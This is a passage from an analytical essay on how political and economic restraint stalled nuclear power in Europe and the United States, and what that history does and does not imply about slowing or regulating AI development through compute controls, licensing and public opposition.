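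Italy's Senate approved its nuclear law by 81 votes to 51, but the law does not authorise any reactors (ABC News, *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The government has 12 months to write detailed rules on licensing, safety and waste. A June 2026 poll found that about 55% of Italians supported new types of reactor, with the strongest support among people too young to remember Chernobyl. But Italians have rejected nuclear power in referendums twice, and opponents could seek another.

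In Switzerland, an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties submitted more than 131,800 signatures in October to keep the ban on new nuclear plants, and voters could decide as early as 28 February 2027, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Switzerland has to import about a fifth of its electricity in winter. Supporters of reactors say the country needs steady winter power, while opponents want to spend the money on renewables.

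In Spain, the restraint weakened under a government that still supported it. In August 2026, ministers let the two Almaraz reactors run until June 2030 instead of closing in 2027 and 2028. They said wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had made energy prices too uncertain, but they kept 2035 as the final closing date for the whole fleet (World Nuclear News, *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant*, 2026). Conservative parties won the election on 29 November, and the two that may form a government, the People's Party and Vox, had both promised to repeal the closures (Europa Press, *La derogación del cierre nuclear, promesa y reto*, 2026). Heatmap News notes that energy did not decide the election, so the result is not a clear vote for nuclear power.

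Germany would find it hardest to return to nuclear power. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since May 2025, has called the phase-out a mistake, but he governs with the Social Democrats, who helped create it. Companies are also dismantling the plants. In October 2025 they demolished the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

Ireland's legal ban also stands, despite a campaign by some members of the governing Fianna Fáil party to lift it (Byrne, *The push to lift Ireland's nuclear ban*, 2026).

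### Why repeal does not restart an industry

Lifting a ban does not bring back the companies and workers that built the earlier reactors. American and European suppliers lost most of their orders for decades, and Vogtle's builders had to train a new workforce. A supplier that wants to make large reactor parts again must invest in machinery and inspections before it knows whether it will get a second customer.

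The first small reactors will not be cheap, although making the same parts many times in a factory is supposed to lower costs. Industry estimates cited by ABC News put a 300-megawatt unit at $3.5 billion to $7 billion, or about $11,700 to $23,300 per kilowatt. The federal estimate for a large American reactor is $7,821 per kilowatt, but that excludes interest, which the industry estimates may include.

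Tonin and Qvist (2026), in *Can small nuclear reactors deliver for Europe?*, argue that the savings depend on ordering a whole fleet. They cite a model in which the fourth unit costs about one-sixth less than the first. Even with that saving, the cost would range from about $9,700 to $19,400 per kilowatt. They doubt that any single European country can provide enough orders in the short term, so several governments would have to choose the same design.

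Investors also want protection against risk. Sweden offers state loans, shares some of the risk and provides a "two-way contract for difference", according to World Nuclear News' *Blykalla seeks state aid for second SMR plant* (2026). If the contract set a price of €90 per megawatt-hour, for example, the state would pay the owner €30 when the market price was €60, and the owner would pay back €10 when it was €100. This gives the owner a steady income to repay its debts, while taxpayers carry the risk of low prices.

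Nuclear Newswire's *A flurry of nuclear developments in Sweden* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Swedish government had received four applications for this aid, which it limits to 5,000 megawatts. An application does not guarantee a site. Sweden Herald's *Poll shows many Danes worried about planned nuclear reactors at Barsebäck* (2026) reports that one company wants to build two large reactors at Barsebäck, but the site's owner says it will not provide land. The article also cites a poll in which about 40% of Danes said they were worried about the plan.

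The competition has also changed. In the 1970s utilities mostly compared reactors with coal plants. Lazard's 2025 estimates for new American plants were $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power, $48 to $109 for efficient gas plants and $38 to $78 for large solar farms. The comparison somewhat favors solar power, which costs more if it has to be stored for the night. But solar and wind farms can open in stages within a few years, while a reactor earns nothing until it is complete. An investor who waits ten years for a reactor also risks that batteries will have made its electricity too expensive to sell.

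The growth of renewables has created new opponents of nuclear power too. Some Swiss supporters of solar power want to keep the ban on new reactors because they fear that reactors would compete for subsidies and discourage investment. Their objection has little to do with accidents, so they could still oppose reactors even if voters came to regard them as safe.

### Could unused designs allow rapid catching up?

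Some people expect nuclear power to recover quickly once the rules allow it. They argue that engineers kept designing better reactors during the stall, so builders can now use several generations of improvements. On this view, the restraint only delayed progress, and the industry could make up much of the delay, although it would first need time to rebuild.

The Long Mott project partly supports this argument. Its reactors hold their fuel in balls, like the old German design that China copied, so X-energy did not have to invent the basic idea. But American regulators last approved construction of a gas-cooled reactor of this general kind nearly 60 years ago. Dow and X-energy still have to finish the engineering, find suppliers and win an operating licence. If the plant opens early in the next decade, it will start producing its 320 megawatts at least five years after the permit application.

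Even a design that regulators have approved may not be ready to build cheaply. Westinghouse's AP1000 was approved before Vogtle was built, and the project still went far over budget. Builders have to build a design to learn most of what goes wrong, such as which parts fit badly, which instructions confuse workers and which suppliers deliver late.

The model that Tonin and Qvist cite also implies slow progress. The fourth unit costs one-sixth less than the first, and since the number built has doubled twice by then, cost falls by about 9% with each doubling. If that rate stayed constant, halving the cost would take 7.6 doublings, or almost 200 reactors, about twice the number in the American fleet. A better design could start from a lower price, but existing estimates for small reactors do not suggest a lower starting price.

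China caught up by building the same few reactor models repeatedly with state support. Other countries could copy its designs much faster than its supply chain. The unused designs therefore make a recovery possible, but it would be slow because of the lost decades of building.

### Does faster licensing endanger safety?

Critics fear that governments are weakening safety rules to serve technology companies. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* says that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and cannot safely match the pace of AI development. It argues that the United States is accepting a risk of catastrophe to try to meet the AI industry's demand. It summarises a longer report by Guerra and Khlaaf, who also defend the radiation standards that the president told the NRC to reconsider.

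The regulator's independence is another concern. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a cause. A fixed deadline can also put pressure on staff. If they find a serious problem in the seventeenth month of an 18-month review, they must reject the application, approve it with the problem unresolved, or miss the deadline. The 1970s hearings on emergency cooling exposed disagreements among experts, but those hearings alone took a year and a half.

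Reformers reply that a quick review can still be careful. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the Long Mott decision showed that the agency could carry out rigorous reviews on a predictable schedule. X-energy's chief executive credited efficient staff work and reforms that Congress had ordered over the previous six years. Reformers can also point to the months the old NRC spent on notices and other paperwork that did not improve safety.

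Past evidence gives only limited support to the critics' argument about speed. Benson found fewer incidents at reactors that had undergone longer operating-licence reviews, but no such benefit from longer construction-permit reviews. Clinch River and Long Mott have only their construction permits, so their operating-licence reviews, which seemed to matter more, are still to come. Weakening a standard is also more worrying than reviewing faster under the same one, so the critics' argument is stronger where the orders seek to change the standards, especially if the agency's commissioners fear dismissal for resisting.

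### How long the restrictions held

Bans on new reactors have often lasted for decades. Austria's has stood for 48 years and Denmark's exclusion of nuclear power for 41. Italy took 39 years from its first referendum to pass the new law allowing a return to nuclear power, and an earlier attempt failed in 2011. Switzerland's ban may not last ten years. Some American states have kept their bans, but Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed theirs between 2016 and 2022, after roughly 25 to 45 years.

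Plans to close working reactors were easier to reverse, because each closing date gave the owner and its customers a new reason to object. Sweden kept its phase-out policy for 30 years but closed only two of its twelve reactors. Belgium repealed its law after 22 years, by which time several reactors had shut. Spain's plan is in doubt after seven years, and no reactor has closed under it yet. Germany reversed course in 2010 and again in 2011, then closed its remaining reactors. Its phase-out may now last because rebuilding the reactors would cost far more than keeping them open would have.

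The commercial stall has also lasted. The United States went about 35 years without starting construction of a reactor, and the four it began in 2013 did not lead to another wave of construction. Britain started building Sizewell B in 1988 and did not pour the first concrete for its next reactor, at Hinkley Point C, until 2018. That project needed a government price guarantee.

Energy crises did the most to weaken political restrictions in Europe, as governments looked for alternatives to imported gas. Fading memories of Chernobyl and concern about climate change also helped. In the United States, electricity demand from data centres gave politicians and companies a new reason to want reactors. These pressures have led to new laws and purchase agreements, but few private companies can yet afford to build new reactors without government help.

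## How far does the nuclear case carry over to AI?

People who want to slow AI cite nuclear power to answer the objection that nobody can. According to *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP*, a major obstacle to public support for a pause is the belief that one is impossible. The argument from nuclear power has two premises:

1. Ordinary institutions, such as regulators, courts and local governments, held back a valuable technology for decades.
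2. AI resembles nuclear power in the respects that made this possible.

If both are true, ordinary institutions could also slow AI. This conclusion is only about feasibility, so someone could accept it and still think slowing AI would be a mistake.

The first premise is only partly true of the United States, where weak demand and a shortage of money would have cut orders steeply even without opposition. It fits Austria, Denmark and Germany better, because voters or governments there decided against nuclear power. The second premise is harder to judge, since AI is changing quickly and people disagree about which similarities matter.

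### How researchers use nuclear analogies

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: early attempts to control nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group, about seven works, draws mainly on civilian industries.

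Those seven treat nuclear regulation as a model to adapt. Some propose requiring AI developers to show that their risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. Others cover how the industry reports accidents and near misses, or liability laws that make a plant's operator responsible for damage, cap that liability and require insurance. Several also draw on aviation, medicine or finance. Hatz does not describe any of them as a study of why utilities stopped ordering reactors.

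The count may understate the interest in power plants. Hatz's example search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but not "nuclear power", and the review left out works that made no recommendations about AI.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, point to policies that will not work, and lead people to take ambitious proposals seriously. The nuclear stall can lead people to take such proposals seriously even if nuclear power does not closely resemble AI. But unless similar methods would work on AI, the stall is not evidence that slowing AI would succeed.

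### The view from 1978

Heninger makes the argument most fully in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts. He asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, in Heninger's account, regulators kept adding rules until new plants were not worth building, and the rest of the economy continued to grow.

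Heninger thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they assume that only something terrible could stop it, or that stopping it would be terrible. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that without AI, the chance of death or severe decline within a century was more than 50%.

The thought experiment exaggerates the surprise. Heninger concedes in a footnote that the dates run from the start of construction at one plant to the end of construction at another. Utilities finished dozens of reactors between those dates. A well-informed person in 1978 also had plenty of warning, because orders had already collapsed. The thought experiment is stronger if it starts in 1973, when orders peaked, but then the listener would also have had to foresee the slump in demand.

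Even so, Heninger is right that a large industry can stop expanding without a catastrophe or a dictatorship. It is less clear how long that could last for AI. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI policy, thinks ordinary regulation might hold AI back for about 50 years, but argues that an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state" because the technology would keep getting cheaper.

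To illustrate Barnett's reasoning, suppose an international ban made computer chips eleven times as expensive. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, close to its historical rate, it would return to its old level in less than nine years. Better algorithms would shorten the delay. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by half about every nine months. If both trends continued, the effect of the ban would last about two years.

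Reactors had no such trend in their favour and became more expensive as utilities stopped ordering them. Heninger expects a long pause to slow progress in algorithms too, because money and talented people would move elsewhere. That happened to the nuclear industry, so it is plausible for AI. But chips have many other uses, so manufacturers would keep improving them unless the restrictions covered those uses too.

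Heninger also doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation, because any institution survives only if each new generation wants to keep it. The history of nuclear power is too short to show whether restrictions on a technology can last for centuries.

Barnett also warns that a temporary pause might become permanent, and points to Germany, where a three-month suspension in 2011 led to the final phase-out. This example is weaker than it looks, because the suspension revived a policy Germany had already adopted in a 2002 law rather than accidentally creating a new one.

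In *This Time Is Always Different*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) argues more broadly that no committee has ever had the power to wait until a big change seemed good and only then allow it. Hanson adds that such bodies have usually blocked change indefinitely. When a reader asked for an example, the answer in the comments was nuclear energy.

The NRC is a partial counterexample, because it paused licensing in 1976 and again after Three Mile Island, and resumed both times. Both pauses were short breaks in an existing licensing system, and they came when utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. They are evidence that a regulator can resume approvals, though the industry may not recover when it does.

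### Norms, blame and practice

Rick Korzekwa concluded from AI Impacts' three case studies that social norms can be strong enough to stop people from pursuing a valuable technology, especially when those norms support enforceable rules. An executive would risk their reputation just by proposing to build a reactor that violated safety standards. Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people regarded breaking AI regulations the same way.

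The nuclear case is weak evidence of the norm's power by itself, because a utility that ignored the rules would also lose its licence. The norm also depends on rules that define the offence, and regulators would find it harder to define a dangerous AI system than a reactor. Korzekwa adds that many people have already built careers in AI, which makes a taboo on the research less likely. Norms also differ between countries. Building a reactor has long been far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

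Another lesson is that regulators get blamed when they approve something harmful, but rarely when they reject something useful. Korzekwa suspects this is one reason they can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars, but is unsure whether an AI regulator would have the same incentives. One model for such a regulator might be the committees that must approve medical research on people.

American history limits this lesson, because licensing first slowed under the AEC, which had a duty to promote nuclear power. Politicians can also push a regulator towards approval, as President Trump did in 2025 when he gave the NRC fixed deadlines. An AI regulator would probably face that pressure from the start. In January 2025 Trump asked his advisers for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", according to Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*.

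Korzekwa's third lesson is that limits on using a technology also slow its development, because people improve at building it through practice. The evidence that reactors would have kept getting cheaper is poor, but the loss of experienced workers clearly hurt the builders of the Vogtle plant.

Whether this would happen with AI depends on how much developers need to release their systems to improve them. Korzekwa is very uncertain about this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. A ban on releases would therefore not immediately stop development, though it would cut the income that helps pay for it. Reactor builders have less freedom to develop without deploying, because they can only learn how a full-sized plant works by building one.

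### The money at stake

AI companies have a stronger reason to build than utilities had. Much of nuclear power's value would have been cleaner air, which utilities could not charge for. AI companies can charge their users directly, so Korzekwa expects the value of AI to be easier to capture.

More money is also at stake in AI than in nuclear power. AI laboratories are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, according to Axios. Heninger estimates that doubling nuclear power's share of American electricity would have saved $16 billion a year in direct costs. Even $200 billion would be more than twelve times that. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an investment and the other a yearly saving, but investors would not commit so much unless they expected to get it back.

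However, heavy investment does not guarantee that an industry will keep growing. American utilities also invested heavily in reactors, then cancelled many of them when demand and money ran short. AI could stall in a similar way if its income disappoints investors, but that would be a commercial failure rather than restraint.

AI may also pay back its investment sooner than nuclear power. In a discussion of the AI Impacts essay, one reader noted that a reactor takes about six to eight years to build and longer to recover its cost. A company can train and release an AI system within a year, and the reader thought the system would probably break even a few years later. Politicians would therefore see the benefits sooner and have more reason to oppose restrictions.

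Training an AI model takes less time than building a reactor, so interest has less time to build up and the project is less vulnerable to the delays that hurt utilities. An AI company would worry more about losing its lead, but a rule that delayed every competitor equally would remove much of that worry. Data centres and their power supplies take longer to build than a model takes to train, so this part of the industry is more like nuclear power in this respect.

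One participant in the same discussion replied that the important factor is how valuable governments think AI will be. In this participant's view, few policymakers in 2023 expected AI to produce economic growth of 20% a year within a decade. They might have expected an extra percentage point of growth, which would make AI comparable to other technologies that countries have turned down. As evidence, the participant cited Britain's main strategy document, which mentioned AI 15 times and "nuclear" 43 times. Word counts are weak evidence, and the American plan for AI dominance suggests that governments have since become more interested.

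Nuclear power also has many substitutes. Countries that rejected reactors burned coal and gas or imported power, and their citizens noticed little difference when they turned on a light. If a country gave up advanced AI, people would do some of the work and some would not get done.

Rivalry between countries may be the most important difference. France's reactors did not make Denmark weaker. But Just Security warns that a slowdown in American AI could let China move ahead in economic and military uses. A government that believes this will be reluctant to slow down unless its rivals do too, even if its voters want it to.

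### Finding the people to regulate

A reactor is hard to build in secret because it needs a large site and years of construction, so regulators and neighbours know about it long before it runs. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI system may look the same as one updating a search engine. Another reader of Heninger's essay listed failed prohibitions, including those on alcohol, drugs and pirated films, and noted that people can break these more easily and secretly than they can build a reactor.

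People can also copy software. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. If these leak, someone else can run the model without repeating the training. During the nuclear stall, existing plants kept running, but nobody could copy them. If governments stopped the training of new AI models, people could still run more copies of existing ones wherever they had enough computers.

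The usual reply is that governments can regulate the equipment instead of the software. Heninger notes that leading AI models need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and fairly easy to track. Only one or a few companies in the world can do some stages of advanced chipmaking. A government could therefore require a licence for large data centres, or restrict who may buy the chips, without inspecting every program.

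Hatz describes several proposals of this kind, which borrow from controls on uranium and other nuclear material. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Developers can also release a model's weights for anyone to download, and nothing comparable is possible with uranium. These controls would also weaken over time if better algorithms let developers train dangerous systems in smaller facilities.

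Data centres already face opposition like that at Bodega Bay and Seabrook. A record number were cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to figures in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that public opposition was becoming a "binding constraint", particularly on new data centres. This is the best current evidence that local politics can slow AI. But a developer that loses one site may build at another, as Consolidated Edison did after giving up Ravenswood.

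Restraint as successful as the nuclear stall might not be enough for AI. Korzekwa observes that the risks of older technologies mostly grew with the amount built. Two nuclear plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger the whole world.

The benefit of partial restraint depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and stopping nine companies would reduce it to 5%. But if the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system is certain to cause a disaster, stopping nine only delays the disaster.

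The same problem applies between countries. Danes could keep reactors out of Denmark and avoid most of the risks they feared, although they still worried about the Swedish plant at Barsebäck, across the water. Heninger thinks restrictions in one leading country can slow a technology elsewhere, because groups of skilled researchers are hard to move or recreate. The nuclear evidence for this is doubtful, since France, South Korea and China kept building reactors after American orders stopped.

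### Does nuclear power warn against regulating AI?

Many supporters of technology draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Andreessen claims that the principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime".

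*The Enemies of Progress* applies this view to AI. It claims that the NRC banned new nuclear plants for 50 years and that old regulations, such as energy permits, are now holding back AI. The NRC imposed no such ban. It licensed dozens of reactors after 1975 and later allowed construction at Vogtle. *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy* argues more carefully that activists in the 1970s made regulation so heavy that reactors became uneconomic, but warns that this does not justify sweeping claims in favour of every new technology.

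For AI to stall as nuclear power did, regulators would have to keep changing the rules during expensive projects, and the extra cost would have to make AI uncompetitive with human workers or older software. Investors and skilled staff would then have to leave, so that the industry could not easily recover when the rules were relaxed. Reactors were especially vulnerable because they took so long to build, and electricity demand weakened while interest rates rose. Most AI projects are shorter, and demand for data centres is growing.

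The warning from nuclear power still partly applies to AI. Safety rules were probably the largest single cause of rising reactor costs after 1970, though regulators did not intend to end the industry. A series of AI rules that each seem reasonable could together make some products too expensive to develop. The nuclear case is a reason to monitor the combined cost of these rules rather than to oppose all of them.

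The economist John Quiggin (2023) questions whether nuclear power is the right example of technological progress. Solar power has become far cheaper, and the world was at the time adding about 400 gigawatts of it a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all nuclear plants. This comparison overstates solar power's output, because a gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of reactors. Quiggin's point is still a fair reply to the idea that holding back one technology holds back progress in general. However, cheap solar power came too late to help people who breathed coal smoke in the 1980s.

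Another version of the warning attributes nuclear power's stall to accidents rather than regulators. Just Security argues that a large AI disaster could turn the public against the technology and lead to harsh rules, so light oversight now would protect the industry. It recommends keeping technical experts in government, testing advanced models and creating a central system for reporting AI incidents. Its evidence includes a statistical link between Three Mile Island and a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide.

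Gruber (2026) quotes a similar argument from Jim Prosser, who writes that disasters killed nuclear power and that the industry had not earned enough public trust to survive them. Prosser says over a hundred planned American reactors were cancelled after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. By the federal count, at most 71 were. American orders had also collapsed before either accident, so construction would have fallen anyway.

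Nuclear accidents clearly mattered in Italy, and they made a recovery less likely in the United States. It is therefore reasonable to think that preventing an early AI disaster would also prevent an overreaction to it. People who want AI to succeed use this argument to support some regulation.

Safety rules helped stall nuclear power in the United States, but so did weak demand, high interest rates and poor management, which together did much of the harm to the industry. The American case is therefore weaker evidence about restraint than either side of the AI debate tends to assume. Both sides often claim that safety rules stopped nuclear power, which advocates of slowing AI take as proof that restraint works and opponents of regulation take as proof that it does harm.

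### Slowing the right things

A society may be able to restrain a technology without being able to choose which parts it restrains. Opposition to reactors helped keep coal plants running in the United States and Germany, although coal smoke killed far more people than reactors did. Restraining nuclear power therefore did not reliably reduce total harm.

Public concern is a poor guide to danger. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* notes that some earlier American nuclear accidents attracted much less attention than Three Mile Island, even though they killed people and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. Reactions to Chernobyl also varied widely across Europe, and their strength was unrelated to how badly the radiation had affected each country.

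Timing and publicity explain part of the American reaction to Three Mile Island. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and reporters often compared the accident to the film. An AI accident could also attract attention for reasons that have little to do with its seriousness. After a fatal crash involving a driverless car, for example, a government might restrict driverless cars and do nothing about the training of more dangerous systems.

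The official response to an accident may also be ineffective. According to *Lessons from Three Mile Island*, the reforms to the NRC did little to reduce the risk of a meltdown, because the agency often failed to inspect plants and did not know enough to tell what needed to change. The paper says the industry's own efforts worked better. It relies largely on the agency's internal reports, however, and does not measure how much either set of changes reduced the risk. It also acknowledges that one accident is weak evidence about AI.

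It recommends preparing specific policies before an accident happens and finding political allies. American opponents of nuclear power gained strength by working with the environmental and anti-weapons movements. But allies have their own aims. Until recently, opposition to AI centred on lost jobs, faked images, electricity bills and data centres, according to Axios. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill may stop objecting if the company pays for its own power plant, even if the company uses the data centre to train a dangerous AI system.

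Governments could prepare to restrain AI before deciding whether to do so. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) argues that they can still preserve this option while giving up relatively little, but may lose it if they wait. Nuclear history supports acting early, since opponents stopped reactors most easily before construction began.

The nuclear case also suggests that giving a regulator precise powers does not limit its effects to dangerous projects. American regulators could examine each reactor separately, demand changes to one and approve another. But the cost of changing rules and the fear of delay affected the whole industry, including companies that might have built safe plants. An AI regulator with the power to stop only the most dangerous training runs could also affect the whole industry if developers could not predict which projects it would stop.
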